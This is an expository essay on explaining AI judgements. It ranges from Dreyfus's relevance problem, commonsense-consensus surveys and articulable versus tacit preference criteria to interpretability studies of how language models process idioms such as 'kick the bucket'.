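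Adding rules for finding the relevant facts, such as "at a birthday party, check the candles", leads to a regress like Ryle's, because the program would need to know which facts were relevant before it could recognise a birthday party. Dreyfus concluded that people find relevant facts without applying rules, because they are always already in some situation, with a body, needs and habits, which makes certain things stand out to them.

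A trained network avoids part of this problem, because attention draws on every earlier word in the prompt and the network doesn't have to search a list of facts for relevant ones. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart accepted in 1988 that networks could do without explicit rules, but they suspected that a network would have to resemble the human brain quite closely to generalise as people do. Current models successfully fill gaps in instructions, which counts against that suspicion, at least for text tasks.

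### Whether an explanation can leave things out

Even if a model judges correctly, Dreyfus's point about relevance seems to show that nobody could fully explain its judgement by listing premises:

1. For any finite list of conditions under which the guest should leave the cake, some further circumstance would reverse the answer.
2. An explanation is complete only if it states everything that the judgement depends on.
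3. Every explanation that a person can write or read is finite.
4. Therefore, no explanation of the judgement is complete.

McCarthy's dunce and Dreyfus's racehorse make the premise about finite lists plausible, but they do not prove it. A finite rule can cover infinitely many cases, as the rules of addition do. A model's weights are also finite, and together with the software that runs them they determine how it responds to any prompt. The examples support the weaker claim that no list written in ordinary words and short enough to read will cover every case. A catch-all such as "leave the cake unless something shows that it is on offer" could shorten the list, but it helps only a reader who already knows what would show that the cake is on offer.

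The premise about completeness is easier to reject. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) that people who ask why something happened often want to know why it happened rather than a particular alternative. His preference for modern plays explains why he saw *Jumpers*, a modern play, rather than *Candide*, but not why he went to the theatre last night instead of staying at home. On his account, a good answer cites a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the case of the alternative. It need not mention the many causes they share, such as the theatres being open.

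Tim Miller reached a similar conclusion in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a review of research in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He found that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They select one or two causes from a very large number, guided by the contrast they have in mind and by what they think the listener already knows. This kind of explanation differs slightly from a counterfactual one, which states what would have to change for the outcome to be different.

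The cake case fits this account well. If asked "Why did you eat the olives but not the cake?", the guest can reply that the birthday girl has yet to blow out her candles. She doesn't mention that there is no card or that the friends haven't cancelled, but her reply would still satisfy anyone who asked. The right answer depends on the contrast in the question. If asked why she left the cake rather than asking the host about it, she might say that she didn't want to seem greedy.

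This defeats the argument if the aim is to answer someone's question, but not if the aim is to prepare someone to judge new cases, because the listener then has to supply everything the answer left out. A listener who hears about the candles can infer that a slice will be fine later, but only because she already knows what birthday candles are for.

### When the background is not shared

Short explanations like this are usually safe between people because the speaker and the listener fill the gaps in the same way, but a model may not. A model that merely associates "birthday cake" with "don't touch" could still give the unlit candles as its reason. The candles are a real difference between the cake and the olives, so most people would be satisfied with that answer and would wrongly expect the model to accept taking a slice later.

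A column in Communications of the ACM raises a similar worry about medicine, asking how far anyone can trust a diagnostic system that shares little knowledge with the physician beyond the raw data. The qualification problem shows that we can't write out the whole background, but we can check parts of it by changing one circumstance at a time (the candles, the card, the guest's birthday) and seeing whether the model's answer changes when a person's would. If it does, we have some reason to fill the gaps in the model's explanations as we would fill a person's.

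### Whose common sense

Such a check needs a human answer to compare with, and people do not always agree on one. In Whiting and Watts's survey, each person rated 50 randomly chosen claims. CSSLab explains that the raters said whether they agreed with each claim and whether they thought most other people would. A claim counts as common sense to the extent that people agree about it and know that they agree.

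Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, give the formula. If *d* is the share of people who agree with a claim, and *a* is the share who correctly predict the majority's view, the claim's score is:

m = √(c × a), where c = 2 × |d − 0.5|

The consensus *c* is 0 when people are evenly split and 1 when they are unanimous. In one example, 19 of 22 raters agreed with the claim "Experience is imperative to run a country", a consensus of 73%, and 21 expected most others to agree. The claim's score is 83%. Only 12 of 21 raters agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up."

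People agreed most on plain facts about the physical world, and less on opinions, social life and figures of speech. Race and political leaning made little difference to what people counted as common sense. Whiting and Watts also looked for groups of people who all agreed on a set of claims. They used a statistical model to predict the missing ratings. Most of these groups either had few people or agreed on few claims.

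The cake case depends on a social custom, a kind of subject the raters agreed less about. But the survey used general statements, including many proverbs, and people may well agree more about what to do in a particular kitchen than about whether a proverb is true. The raters were all English-speaking residents of the United States. A guest from a country without birthday candles might find the host's offer unclear, and "the candles are still unlit" would explain nothing to that guest. An explanation can therefore be adequate for one community but not for another, even when the judgement and the model are the same.

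Nguyen and colleagues put the same two questions to 35 language models. They scored each model on how often it agreed with the human majority and how often it predicted the majority's view. Twenty-five ranked below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, ranked above 64.5% of the participants, while Claude 3 Opus ranked above only about a third. Within model families, a tenfold increase in size went with an average rise of 8.6 percentage points.

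They also treated each model's probability of answering "yes" as the share of an imaginary population that would agree, and used these shares to score every claim. When they randomly split the human raters in half, the two halves' scores correlated at 0.60. No model's scores correlated with the human scores above 0.43. Many models gave probabilities close to 0 or 1, even on claims that divided people.

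The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, so their ranking is weak evidence about current ones. The overconfidence, however, also appears in newer models. *CogGym* (2026), a benchmark built from published experiments on human cognition, found that the judgements of Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were still systematically more confident and less spread out than people's. Someone who asks such a model about a custom may get no sign that people differ on it.

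### How reliable current models are

Oran Kelly and colleagues at Google tested current models on easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, published in November 2026. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 groups of four. Each group has an original question and three close variants, which might rename the people involved or rearrange a picture. The researchers kept a group only if at least three of four people had solved the original. They also chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the scores probably understate how well models do on everyday questions.

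The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times in a row. On this measure the same five models averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

The measure is strict because it requires sixteen correct answers. The researchers ran each question six times, so each group had 24 answers. A model that got 23 of them right would have a single-try accuracy of 96% for the group. Its score on the strict measure would be only 33%, because four answers drawn at random from the six to the question it once got wrong would all be correct a third of the time. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

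People working alone and without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is below the best models' single-try scores. The researchers did not test people on the variants or on repeated tries, so human consistency is unknown.

Visual errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, made up 73% of the wrong answers. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. A model that judged the cake from a photograph might therefore err because it missed that someone had already cut a slice, even if it had learned the custom perfectly.

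In another 8% of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of a question whose details had changed, such as a riddle with an altered condition. A model with this weakness might conclude that a farmer who kicks a real bucket has died, or refuse a slice of cake when the card reads "help yourself". The benchmark provides little direct evidence about such cases because only seven of its 136 groups test physical common sense or implied meaning.

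## Explanation as a statement of criteria

A person who asks why the model left the birthday cake alone may want written criteria to use at the next party. Such criteria explain a judgement if they let a reader who has not seen the training examples make the same judgement in new cases. A judgement is articulable if someone can write such criteria for it. The criteria only have to lead readers to the right answer often enough, which researchers can measure. They do not have to describe what happened inside the model or cover every far-fetched exception, such as McCarthy's sea monster.

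This kind of explanation appeals to people who train and audit models, because they already work with written criteria. A rubric is a list of qualities to score. A constitution here is a list of principles that a model's answers should follow. Developers have one model grade another's answers against a rubric or constitution, then train the second model to give answers that get high grades. If a program can check an answer, for example by running code the model wrote, they can use the program instead. This kind of training rewards only what the criteria cover. If they covered everything that mattered, an auditor could read them, object to one line and ask the developer to change it, much as a physician could dispute one of MYCIN's rules.

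### Programs, criteria and examples

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such criteria leave out. Its data consist of 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgements of them. About 16 million of the judgements are individually recorded decisions, and the rest come from totals of votes and other engagement. The paper sets 42 prediction tasks in seven fields: mathematics, software, law, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. The tasks include predicting whether maintainers accepted a change to a program, whether a conference accepted a paper, and whether readers voted for a story.

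For each task, the researchers compared three predictors:

- V (for "verifiable") uses only programs that check properties of the text. One program for plot structure looks at a story's length, its paragraphs, and whether words ending in "-ed" and "-ing" stay frequent after the opening third.
- VA adds articulated criteria, which are written in ordinary words. A language model acting as judge reads the text with one criterion at a time and answers 1, 0.5, 0 or "not applicable". A further model combines the scores, using weights that it learns from people's past judgements.
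- VAT, the full model, learns directly from the texts and what people decided about them. The T stands for "tacit". It is a small language model, usually Llama 3.1 8B, and some versions also use the scores from the other two predictors.

They scored each predictor by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen text that people preferred above a randomly chosen text that they did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The two gaps are differences between these scores:

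verifiability gap = AUC(VAT) − AUC(V)

articulability gap = AUC(VAT) − AUC(VA)

Some preferences are harder to predict than others, so the researchers also calculated what share of the full model's advantage over guessing the criteria could match:

articulated share = (AUC(VA) − 0.5) / (AUC(VAT) − 0.5)

### Upvotes on short stories

On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, one person posts an idea for a story and others reply with stories. The task is to predict which stories received more upvotes. Programs alone scored 0.609, programs with criteria written in words scored 0.665, and the full model scored 0.792. The full model therefore beat programs alone by 0.183 (the verifiability gap) and programs with criteria by 0.127 (the articulability gap). Measured from a chance score of 0.5, programs with criteria gained 0.165 and the full model gained 0.292, so the articulated share is about 57%.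 The full model learned the other 43% from examples, and the criteria missed it.

The researchers drew on 53,413 criteria that people had written in online rubrics, professional guidance and community rules. To find new ones, they had several language models read stories that the existing predictors had misjudged and propose criteria that might have helped. Other models screened out proposals unrelated to quality, and the researchers kept the remaining ones that improved the predictions. One of these criteria is whether reading the story aloud reveals stumbles or awkward rhythm, and another is whether small tensions keep the reader turning pages.

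The score was 0.607 with eight criteria, and 144 were needed to reach 0.665. Few people could apply 144 criteria to a story, and a reader would also need the weights. The 57% figure therefore probably overstates what a reader could achieve with a list short enough to use.

The size of the gap is also uncertain, because the time and order of posting predicted upvotes with a score of 0.829, better than the full model. Accounting for timing reduced the gap from 0.097 to 0.037 on the data used for that test. Comparing only stories from similar positions in the posting order reduced it by about 30%.

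### Results by field

Only 28 of the tasks had a full model to compare with, and the figures for gaps come from those. These seven show the range:

| What the predictors had to predict | Programs (V) | Programs and criteria (VA) | Full model (VAT) | Articulated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upvotes on short stories | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Citations of research papers | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
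| Acceptance of software changes | 0.550 | 0.638 | 0.692 | 72% |
| Votes on answers in mathematics | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
| Upvotes on jokes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Agency responses to public comments | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
| Placement of articles on a news homepage | 0.643 | 0.729 | 0.740 | 95% |

Spangher and colleagues report that people's preferences are at least 85% articulable in software, mathematics, journalism and law, but they also report gaps of up to 28% in software and 26% in mathematics. The figures are compatible because 85% describes a typical task in the field, while the larger gaps belong to single tasks. For fiction, peer review and humour, they report a range of 61% to 85%. Peer review and fiction are near the bottom, with gaps of 34% to 39%, while humour is at the top, closer to law than to fiction. Every field had a gap, but two tasks had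 almost none, one predicting which very short stories would appear on an annual best-of list and the other concerning solutions to programming contests.

The result for humour surprised the researchers, who had expected humour to be one of the hardest fields to put into words. Two of the best criteria for jokes were whether people would want to share the joke and how well it used misdirection. Across the humour tasks, programs captured only about a third of what the criteria captured. A judge model can recognise misdirection in a joke when given a description of misdirection, but nobody has written a program that detects it well.

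### Editors and crowds

Choices by expert curators were the easiest to articulate, and votes by large communities were the hardest. For research papers, the articulated share was 64% for conference organisers' choices of which accepted papers to feature, 61% for their decisions on which papers to accept, and 58% for citations. Curators may favour reasons they can state because they have to defend their choices.

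Across the 28 tasks, the gap tended to be larger when more people contributed to each judgement (rank correlation 0.46). According to the paper's appendix, this pattern mostly reflects the difference between editors and crowds, since one person may pick a contest winner while hundreds vote on a story. Differences in how people reached the decision accounted for only about 15% of the variation between tasks.

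Mixing communities with different standards can also create part of an apparent gap between the criteria and the full model. The researchers tried to predict which posts moderators would remove from four Reddit communities for books and long-form writing. With one set of weights for all four, the criteria scored 0.606 and the full model 0.889. With separate weights for each community, the same criteria scored between 0.696 and 0.837. The criteria could largely express the standards that each community's moderators applied, but those standards differed between communities. Separate weights did not help on eight other tasks where the researchers tried them, including the one on story upvotes.

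### Other explanations for the gap

A gap between criteria and examples could arise for reasons unrelated to unstated knowledge, and the researchers tested many of them.

The researchers may have missed some criteria. To estimate how many, they used a method that ecologists use to count animals. If most of the fish in a second catch carry tags from the first, the lake probably holds few others. Similarly, if language models keep proposing criteria that the researchers already have, few useful ones probably remain. For story upvotes, the estimated ceiling was 0.668, barely above the 0.665 already reached. But on five tasks, including the one on citations, the estimate left room for an improvement of more than 0.05, so further searching could narrow those gaps. The search was also almost entirely automatic. No expert wrote a rubric for the study, and a good editor might have written a better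 one.

Poor wording or a weak judge model could also lower the criteria's scores. Rewriting the instructions to suit each judge model improved scores by at most 0.05, and an ideal judge would add an estimated 0.031 at most. Neither change would close the gap for stories.

Irrelevant cues are a more serious problem, because the full model might predict votes from something other than quality. For example, some companies' press releases get more coverage than others', whatever they contain. When the researchers compared only releases from the same company, the gap for press releases fell from 0.107 to 0.065. On 13 tasks, they also subtracted everything in the full model's score that a simple formula could predict from a list of such cues. The full model then beat the criteria on only three tasks, including story upvotes (0.737 against 0.665) and citations. This correction is deliberately harsh.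 If longer stories tend to be better, for instance, it removes the effect of quality along with that of length, so the other ten results leave the question open. For paper acceptance, however, the irrelevant cues alone predicted decisions better than the criteria did, and the researchers do not treat that gap as established.

The full model might also have recognised popular texts from the web pages it was trained on. If so, the gap should be larger for texts from before the end of 2023, when its training data ended. The gap was not larger for those texts on the five tasks that had enough later texts to compare.

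### A story in sixty words

In one of these tests, which bears on what "articulable" means, a language model wrote a 60-word description of each story without knowing its vote count or the researchers' criteria. With all the training data, a predictor trained only on these descriptions scored 0.771, while one trained on the full stories scored 0.802. The descriptions preserved about 77% of the advantage that full stories had over the criteria. In a smaller test, removing all evaluative language from the descriptions made almost no difference.

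A short, plain summary of a story can therefore put into words most of what the full model used. But the researchers could not write down a general statement of which summaries readers would like, and the predictor still had to learn that from tens of thousands of examples.

Two annotators, asked what texts with large gaps had in common, had a similar difficulty. They could name qualities but often could not describe them further. In 62% of cases they pointed to features of the text, such as clear writing or a twist, and in 22% to how it compared with other texts, usually its novelty. One text with a large gap was the BBC headline "Why is Archie not a prince?" The criteria gave it a 10% chance of being among the most-read articles, and the full model gave it 86%. It was among them. New criteria that a language model wrote from texts like these helped no more than ones written from a random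 selection.

### Choosing by the stated criteria

A developer who rewards a model for satisfying a rubric needs to know whether people also prefer the text that scores highest on it. This was tested on 523 groups of stories, where the stories in each group responded to the same prompt. The story the full model scored highest was one that readers had preferred in 73% of groups, compared with 67% for the story that scored highest on the criteria and 54% for a story chosen at random.

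They also had language models write new stories, mixed these with human ones, and used each predictor to rank them all. For one prompt about a necromancer, the top story under the criteria was a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it in dialogue, while the full model's top story was a first-person account with no dialogue. Each predictor ranked the other's top story about tenth out of 22.

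Spangher and colleagues conclude that choosing by stated criteria sacrifices more of people's unstated preferences than choosing with the full model sacrifices of what the criteria measure. They compare this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people aim for it. In the main text, the full model's top choices rank at the 0.7 percentile on the criteria, while the criteria's top choices rank at only 0.6 on the full model. The appendix gives more exact figures of 0.71 and 0.69, averaged over stories, jokes and mathematics answers, with the order reversed for mathematics. The difference is too small to support much of a conclusion, and it may partly reflect the coarse scale on which the judge model scored each criterion. The researchers did not run the more direct test of training a model on either predictor.

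The worry is reasonable. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in 2020 that optimising a measure that omits part of the goal can be worse than not optimising at all. Spangher's group recommends using rubrics where gaps are small, and leaving more decisions to people where gaps are large and further training does not help.

### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

Spangher and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the gap is tacit knowledge. They ruled out other explanations one by one, and they define the gap only as what one trained model can predict and a set of criteria cannot. If some of it is tacit knowledge, the sociologist Harry Collins's classification helps to say of what sort. Collins (2007), in *Bicycling on the Moon*, distinguished two types with different causes, and his later book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* has three:

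- Relational tacit knowledge consists of things that people could describe if somebody made the effort, according to the summary of the book at Chicago Reference. A family that has never told visitors which shelf of the fridge is private has knowledge of this kind.
- Somatic tacit knowledge consists of things that people's bodies can do although they cannot describe how, such as balancing on a bicycle.
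- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society more than to any one person. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, explains that Collins compares the connections between people in a society to those between neurons in a brain.

Collins calls relational tacit knowledge the key to separating the three kinds in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*. A search for criteria can also eliminate this kind, because someone only has to write the missing criterion down. The long search for more criteria in effect tested whether the gap for stories was relational, and the result suggests that most of it was not, at least for the sort of criteria that language models propose. The study did not test for somatic knowledge, which seems unlikely to matter much when people vote on jokes.

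The larger gaps for crowds best fit collective tacit knowledge, which Spangher's group describes as norms that change too often for anyone to put them into words. A result about jokes also fits this kind best. When the researchers trained the full model only on jokes from 2018 or earlier and tested it on jokes from 2019 and 2020, its advantage over the criteria fell from 0.060 to 0.007, while the criteria worked about as well as before. Much of what the full model had learned beyond the criteria was apparently a taste that soon changed. But the same test with news articles and with the acceptance of papers showed little change, and no part of the study tests Collins's categories directly.

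### Criteria that need a skilled reader

The criteria may not explain much even when the articulated share is high. Under the judge model's criterion for misdirection, a joke should set up one interpretation with fair cues, hide another, and then overturn expectations with a justified reveal. To apply this, a reader has to know what makes a cue fair and a reveal justified. Someone who never understands jokes could memorise the criterion and still be unable to use it, like Ryle's dull chess player with his maxims. The criterion works only together with a skill that it does not describe, and that skill may account for most of the judgement.

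Some of the study's results support this objection. The researchers asked the judge model directly whether people would favour each text, without giving it any criteria. Its yes-or-no answers, which state no criteria themselves, scored 0.724 for jokes, about the same as the whole set of criteria. For citations they scored 0.835, far above the criteria's 0.724, although the judge model may have recognised some famous papers. For stories they did worse than the criteria, so there the list added something that the judge model did not supply unprompted.

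People also differ in how they apply written criteria. Spangher's group cites research by Daniel Ho in which food-safety inspectors applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Having inspectors review each other's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not.

The usual reply is that all language depends on unstated skill. According to *Introduction* (2014), a book chapter on tacit knowledge, Polanyi held that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable", and Collins restates this as the claim that strings of symbols mean nothing until someone interprets them. Even to follow "leave the cake if it is uncut", a reader must be able to recognise a cake. If an explanation had to work for a reader with no unstated skills, nobody could explain anything in words. On this view, we should ask only whether a judgement is articulable to a particular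 reader, and it is no objection that another reader would need more help.

This reply is right, but some criteria are still better than others. Anyone with a good sense of humour could reproduce the voters' choices by following the criterion "Choose the joke that people will find funniest", but it explains nothing, because applying it requires the same judgement it is supposed to explain. A useful criterion requires an easier judgement, or at least a different one. Misdirection meets this condition reasonably well, since a reader can recognise it even in a joke that falls flat. Other criteria in the study barely meet it, such as "laugh yield and impact", which concerns how often and how strongly a joke makes people laugh. The 85% figure for humour may therefore reflect the judge model's own sense of humour as much as the criteria.

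### Criteria for the idiom and the cake

A good criterion for the idiom is easy to write. "He kicked the bucket" means that he died, unless the passage describes his foot striking a real bucket. Someone who knows English but has never met the phrase could use this criterion immediately, even on the sentence about the farmer and his forty milk buckets. They would have to work out whether a foot strikes a bucket, but they could do that without knowing the idiom. A program that searches for words such as "pail" or "milk" would do much worse. We should therefore expect a large verifiability gap and a small articulability gap, as with jokes. The criterion would fail mainly when a writer intends both meanings, as in a comic story about a man who dies after kicking a bucket.

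The cake is harder, because a guest told to "leave what the host is saving" still has to make most of the original judgement. More specific criteria avoid this problem because a guest can check them without first deciding whether the cake is on offer. They include whether the cake is whole, whether the candles are still in their box, whether more guests are due, and whether there is a card. But when the signs conflict, such as when there are unlit candles beside a "help yourself" card, the guest needs to know how much weight to give each one. The predictor for stories learned its weights from thousands of votes, and most people presumably learn theirs from going to parties. Families with different customs might also need different weights, like the four communities with different moderators.

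A researcher could measure the gap by describing several thousand kitchens, asking people whether the cake was on offer in each, and comparing written criteria with a model trained on the answers. To explain a particular model's judgement, the researcher would replace people's answers with that model's. The researcher could then either ask the model for its criteria or search for a text that lets people reproduce its answers.

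But a list of criteria that matched every answer would show only that the model conforms to the list, in Davies's sense. For example, if every kitchen in the test had an uncut cake, we could not tell from the answers whether the model had learned the custom or merely avoided birthday cakes.

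## Explanation as mechanism: how a language model reads an idiom

To find out how a model reached its answers, researchers look inside it for a mechanism. In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), the philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver gave a widely used definition of mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". For example, explaining how the heart moves blood means naming its chambers and valves and describing what each one does and in what order.

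A description can have this form and still be wrong. James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) offers a way to test it. On his account, a part is a cause of an outcome if changing only that part would change the outcome. Physiologists can rarely change one part of a heart alone, but researchers can overwrite any activation in a language model and run the same sentence again. In a knockout, they replace a part's activations with zero or an average to see what the part was needed for. In patching, they copy activations from one sentence into the processing of another to see what information those activations carry. If a small set of parts produces a behaviour together, researchers call it a circuit.

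The model parts in the idiom studies are mostly MLP blocks and attention heads. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel. Every head computes its own queries, keys and values, so different heads can move different information between the same two words.

### Why researchers chose idioms

"He kicked the bucket" suits this kind of study because the separate words don't mean "he died", so something inside the model must supply that meaning. The sentence can also be read literally, and a researcher can compare it with "he died" and "he kicked the container", which have one meaning each.

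In their 1994 article *Idioms*, the linguists Geoffrey Nunberg, Ivan Sag and Thomas Wasow distinguished idioms whose parts carry some of the meaning from idioms whose parts do not. In "spill the beans", "spill" corresponds to revealing and "beans" to the secret, which is why "the beans were spilled" keeps its idiomatic meaning. No part of "kick the bucket" corresponds to any part of dying, and people read "the bucket was kicked" only literally. A network could therefore handle "spill the beans" by storing a special sense for each word and combining them as usual, but for "kick the bucket" it has to store a meaning for the whole phrase. The circuit studies so far have not compared the two kinds.

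Earlier work suggested that models store idioms in their early layers. Adi Haviv and colleagues (2023) gave models an idiom without its last word and found that early layers moved the right word to the top of the candidates, while later layers raised its probability. But completing "kick the" with "bucket" doesn't require understanding the phrase. Verna Dankers and colleagues (2022) studied translation, where the meaning matters. When their models translated an idiom non-literally, attention connected the idiom's words more strongly to one another and less to the rest of the sentence.

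### Old or angry

Oh, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, investigated how a model chooses between the two meanings. They worked mainly with Llama 3.2-1B, a small model with about a billion weights and 16 layers. They took 245 idioms from a psychological study in which people had rated the literal meanings as plausible, and put each into a sentence that breaks off before it becomes clear which meaning applies:

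He would kick the bucket because he was so …

If the model continues with "old" or "sick", it has taken the phrase to be about death. If it continues with "angry" or "mad", it has taken it to be about a kick. To get lists of such words, the researchers had a larger model write two paraphrases of each sentence, "He would die because he was so" and "He would kick the container because he was so". They compared the larger model's scores for every possible next word after each paraphrase. The 20 words that the figurative paraphrase favoured most became the figurative list, and the 20 at the other extreme became the literal list. The small model then received two scores for each sentence *s*:

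F(s) = the sum of p(word | s) over the figurative list

L(s) = the sum of p(word | s) over the literal list

An intervention's effect is the score after it minus the score before it. For example, a change in F of −0.30 means words such as "old" and "sick" together lost 30 percentage points of probability.

The researchers first knocked out blocks one at a time at the idiom's words, replacing each block's activations with their average over all the idiom sentences. Knocking out attention in layer 1 (counting from 0) lowered F by 0.30 and raised L by 0.16. Knocking out the MLP block in layer 0, 1 or 2 also made the figurative meaning less likely and the literal one more likely. From layer 4 onwards, knockouts at these words had almost no effect. By then, the model had apparently retrieved the figurative meaning and passed the relevant information to later words.

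To check whether these early blocks were necessary for understanding any sentence, the researchers repeated the knockouts on the paraphrases. The MLP block in layer 0 mattered for all the sentences, but knocking out the one in layer 1 affected the idioms much more than the paraphrases. Three other models, the largest with about 8 billion weights, also retrieved idioms in their early layers.

A knockout can show that a model needs a part, but not that the part carries the figurative meaning. Oh and colleagues therefore ranked the attention heads by how much their removal weakened the figurative meaning and strengthened the literal one, and chose 20. They then copied the activations of these heads and of the early MLP blocks from the idiom sentence into the literal paraphrase, the one about kicking a container. F rose by 0.17 on average and L fell by 0.29, whereas copying randomly chosen parts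 changed both by less than 0.01.

The change in F varied widely across idioms, with a standard deviation of 0.49. Since the change can't exceed 1, an average of 0.17 with that much spread is possible only if F fell for some idioms. The parts carry the figurative meaning for idioms in general, but this experiment doesn't establish that they do so for all 245.

### Two routes to the next word

The model predicts the next word at the end of the sentence, so the idiom's meaning has to reach that point. The researchers suspected that one route went through the word "because", since from layer 4 onward the activations at that word resembled those of the figurative paraphrase more than those of the literal one. The other route would go directly from the idiom to the last word.

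They tested the route through "because" by overwriting the activations at that word with ones from a paraphrase. To test the direct route, they overwrote the activations at the idiom and restored the original ones at "because". The table gives the largest change they found in any layer.

| Route overwritten | Activations copied from | Change in F | Change in L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through "because" | "He would die…" | +0.17 | −0.09 |
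| Through "because" | "He would kick the container…" | −0.10 | +0.13 |
| Direct | "He would die…" | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| Direct | "He would kick the container…" | −0.10 | +0.10 |

Oh and colleagues conclude that the route through "because" favours the figurative meaning and the direct route favours the literal one. The evidence is stronger for the direct route, where overwriting the literal content lowered the score of the literal words by 0.25, while overwriting the figurative content lowered the score of the figurative words by only 0.10. On the route through "because", the corresponding drops were about equal, at 0.09 and 0.10. However, the word "because" comes from the researchers' template. In "He kicked the bucket.", the next token is a full stop, and we don't know whether it would have the same role.

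### What an earlier sentence changes

The researchers then put a sentence before each idiom to make one meaning more likely. For "kick the bucket", they used "His breath rattled after every step" to suggest the figurative meaning, and "The vending machine ate his coins", which gives him a reason to kick something, to suggest the literal one.

After a figurative sentence, knocking out the early MLP blocks lowered F by as much as 0.62 and raised L by as much as 0.66. After a literal sentence, knocking out the block in layer 1 still lowered F by 0.33, so the model was still retrieving the figurative meaning to some extent, even though it no longer fit the context. Knocking out attention in layers 3 to 7 after a literal sentence made the figurative words more likely and the literal ones less likely, so attention in those layers was then counteracting the figurative meaning.

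In another experiment, the researchers left the queries at the idiom unchanged but replaced the keys and values with those from a run with the opposite context. The idiom's words then received information from that context, and the model's interpretation shifted toward it. The shift came mainly from layers 2 to 6 when the original context was literal, but was already visible in layer 0 when the original context was figurative.

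The researchers kept only examples in which the context had shifted the model's scores in the right direction, so the results describe only successful uses of context. The context also always came before the idiom. In the sentence about the farmer who left forty milk buckets to his son, the helpful words come after it. Since attention draws only on earlier words, these later words can't change the activations at "kicked the bucket". The model has to make any correction at later words, which may be one reason it is useful to keep both meanings available.

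### A slice of cake

In *Anatomy of an Idiom* (2025), Andrew Gomes studied an idiom by changing its wording. "That was a piece of cake" means that something was easy, whereas "That was a slice of cake" describes a dessert. Gomes compared how Gemma 2-2B, a model with about two billion weights and 26 layers, processes the two sentences. He wanted to find where the processing diverges and which parts of the model cause the difference.

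He measured how close each sentence came to "That was easy" at each layer by taking the activations *x* at the last word and computing their cosine similarity:

cos θ = (x₁ · x₂) / (‖x₁‖ ‖x₂‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. By layer 4, the idiom's similarity to "That was easy" had reached about 0.6, while the altered versions stayed below about 0.45. The gap did not grow much after that layer.

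Cosine similarity is an imperfect measure of shared meaning. *IdioLink* (Golan Hashiloni, Fadlon and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models that turn texts into lists of numbers so that a search program can find texts with similar meanings. The models often failed to match an idiom such as "break the ice" with the same idea in other words, and relied heavily on shared words and topics. Gomes's comparison is safer than an absolute score because "piece of cake" and "slice of cake" share nearly all their words and neither contains the word "easy".

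To find the circuit, Gomes went through the connections between the model's parts one by one. For each, he replaced the information flowing along it with information from the altered sentence. If this barely reduced the similarity to "That was easy", he left the replacement in place. The connections he could not replace without noticeably reducing the similarity formed the circuit. He repeated this with several altered versions of eight idioms. For "kicked the bucket", he used "booted" and "punched" for the verb and "buckets" and "pail" for the noun, and measured similarity to "He died".

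The heads moved information between the idiom's words mainly in layers 0 to 2, and the figurative meaning emerged in layers 3 to 5. Almost all of this processing took place at the idiom's last word, which makes sense because "a piece of" doesn't determine whether "cake" will follow.

Some heads, which Gomes calls "idiom heads", affected how the model processed many idioms. For instance, replacing the output of head 0 in layer 2 reduced the similarity to "He died" by 0.20. The same head had a clear effect on five of the other seven idioms, including "hit the sack" and "under the weather", but no noticeable effect on the other two, "a piece of cake" and "rocket science".

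He then asked whether this head recognises idioms in general. The model measures how well a query matches a key by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. If the head used a general signal for idioms, the query at "bucket" should match the verbs of other idioms well. The result was 72 with the key at "kicked", but 50, 10 and 22 with the keys at "hit", "missed" and "faced". The other three idioms he tested this way gave similar results, so each idiom has its own direction in the space of queries and keys, even though the idioms share the head.

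The head on its own is rather imprecise. When Gomes replaced "bucket" with "buckets" or "pail", the match with "kicked" was still 66 on average, although "he kicked the pail" doesn't mean that he died. Replacing "kicked" with "booted" or "punched" reduced it to 28. Several heads contribute to each idiom, and together they can be more selective than any single head. Gomes also found that changing "the" to "a" affected how "bucket" draws information from "kicked", which fits with "he kicked a bucket" being only literal.

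### A rule, a lookup table or something in between

These findings best fit a lookup table. Knowing what "hit the sack" means doesn't help anyone work out what "kick the bucket" means, so a model has to learn each phrase separately, like the entries in Fodor and Pylyshyn's phrase book. If it does, we would expect separate directions like Gomes's.

An ordinary lookup table needs an exact match, whereas the idiom heads respond to approximate ones, and the same heads help retrieve many different entries. This makes them a candidate for what Davies calls a causal common factor. Confirming this would require testing the same idiom in many sentences, but Gomes studied a single sentence for each idiom, and Oh and colleagues used one template.

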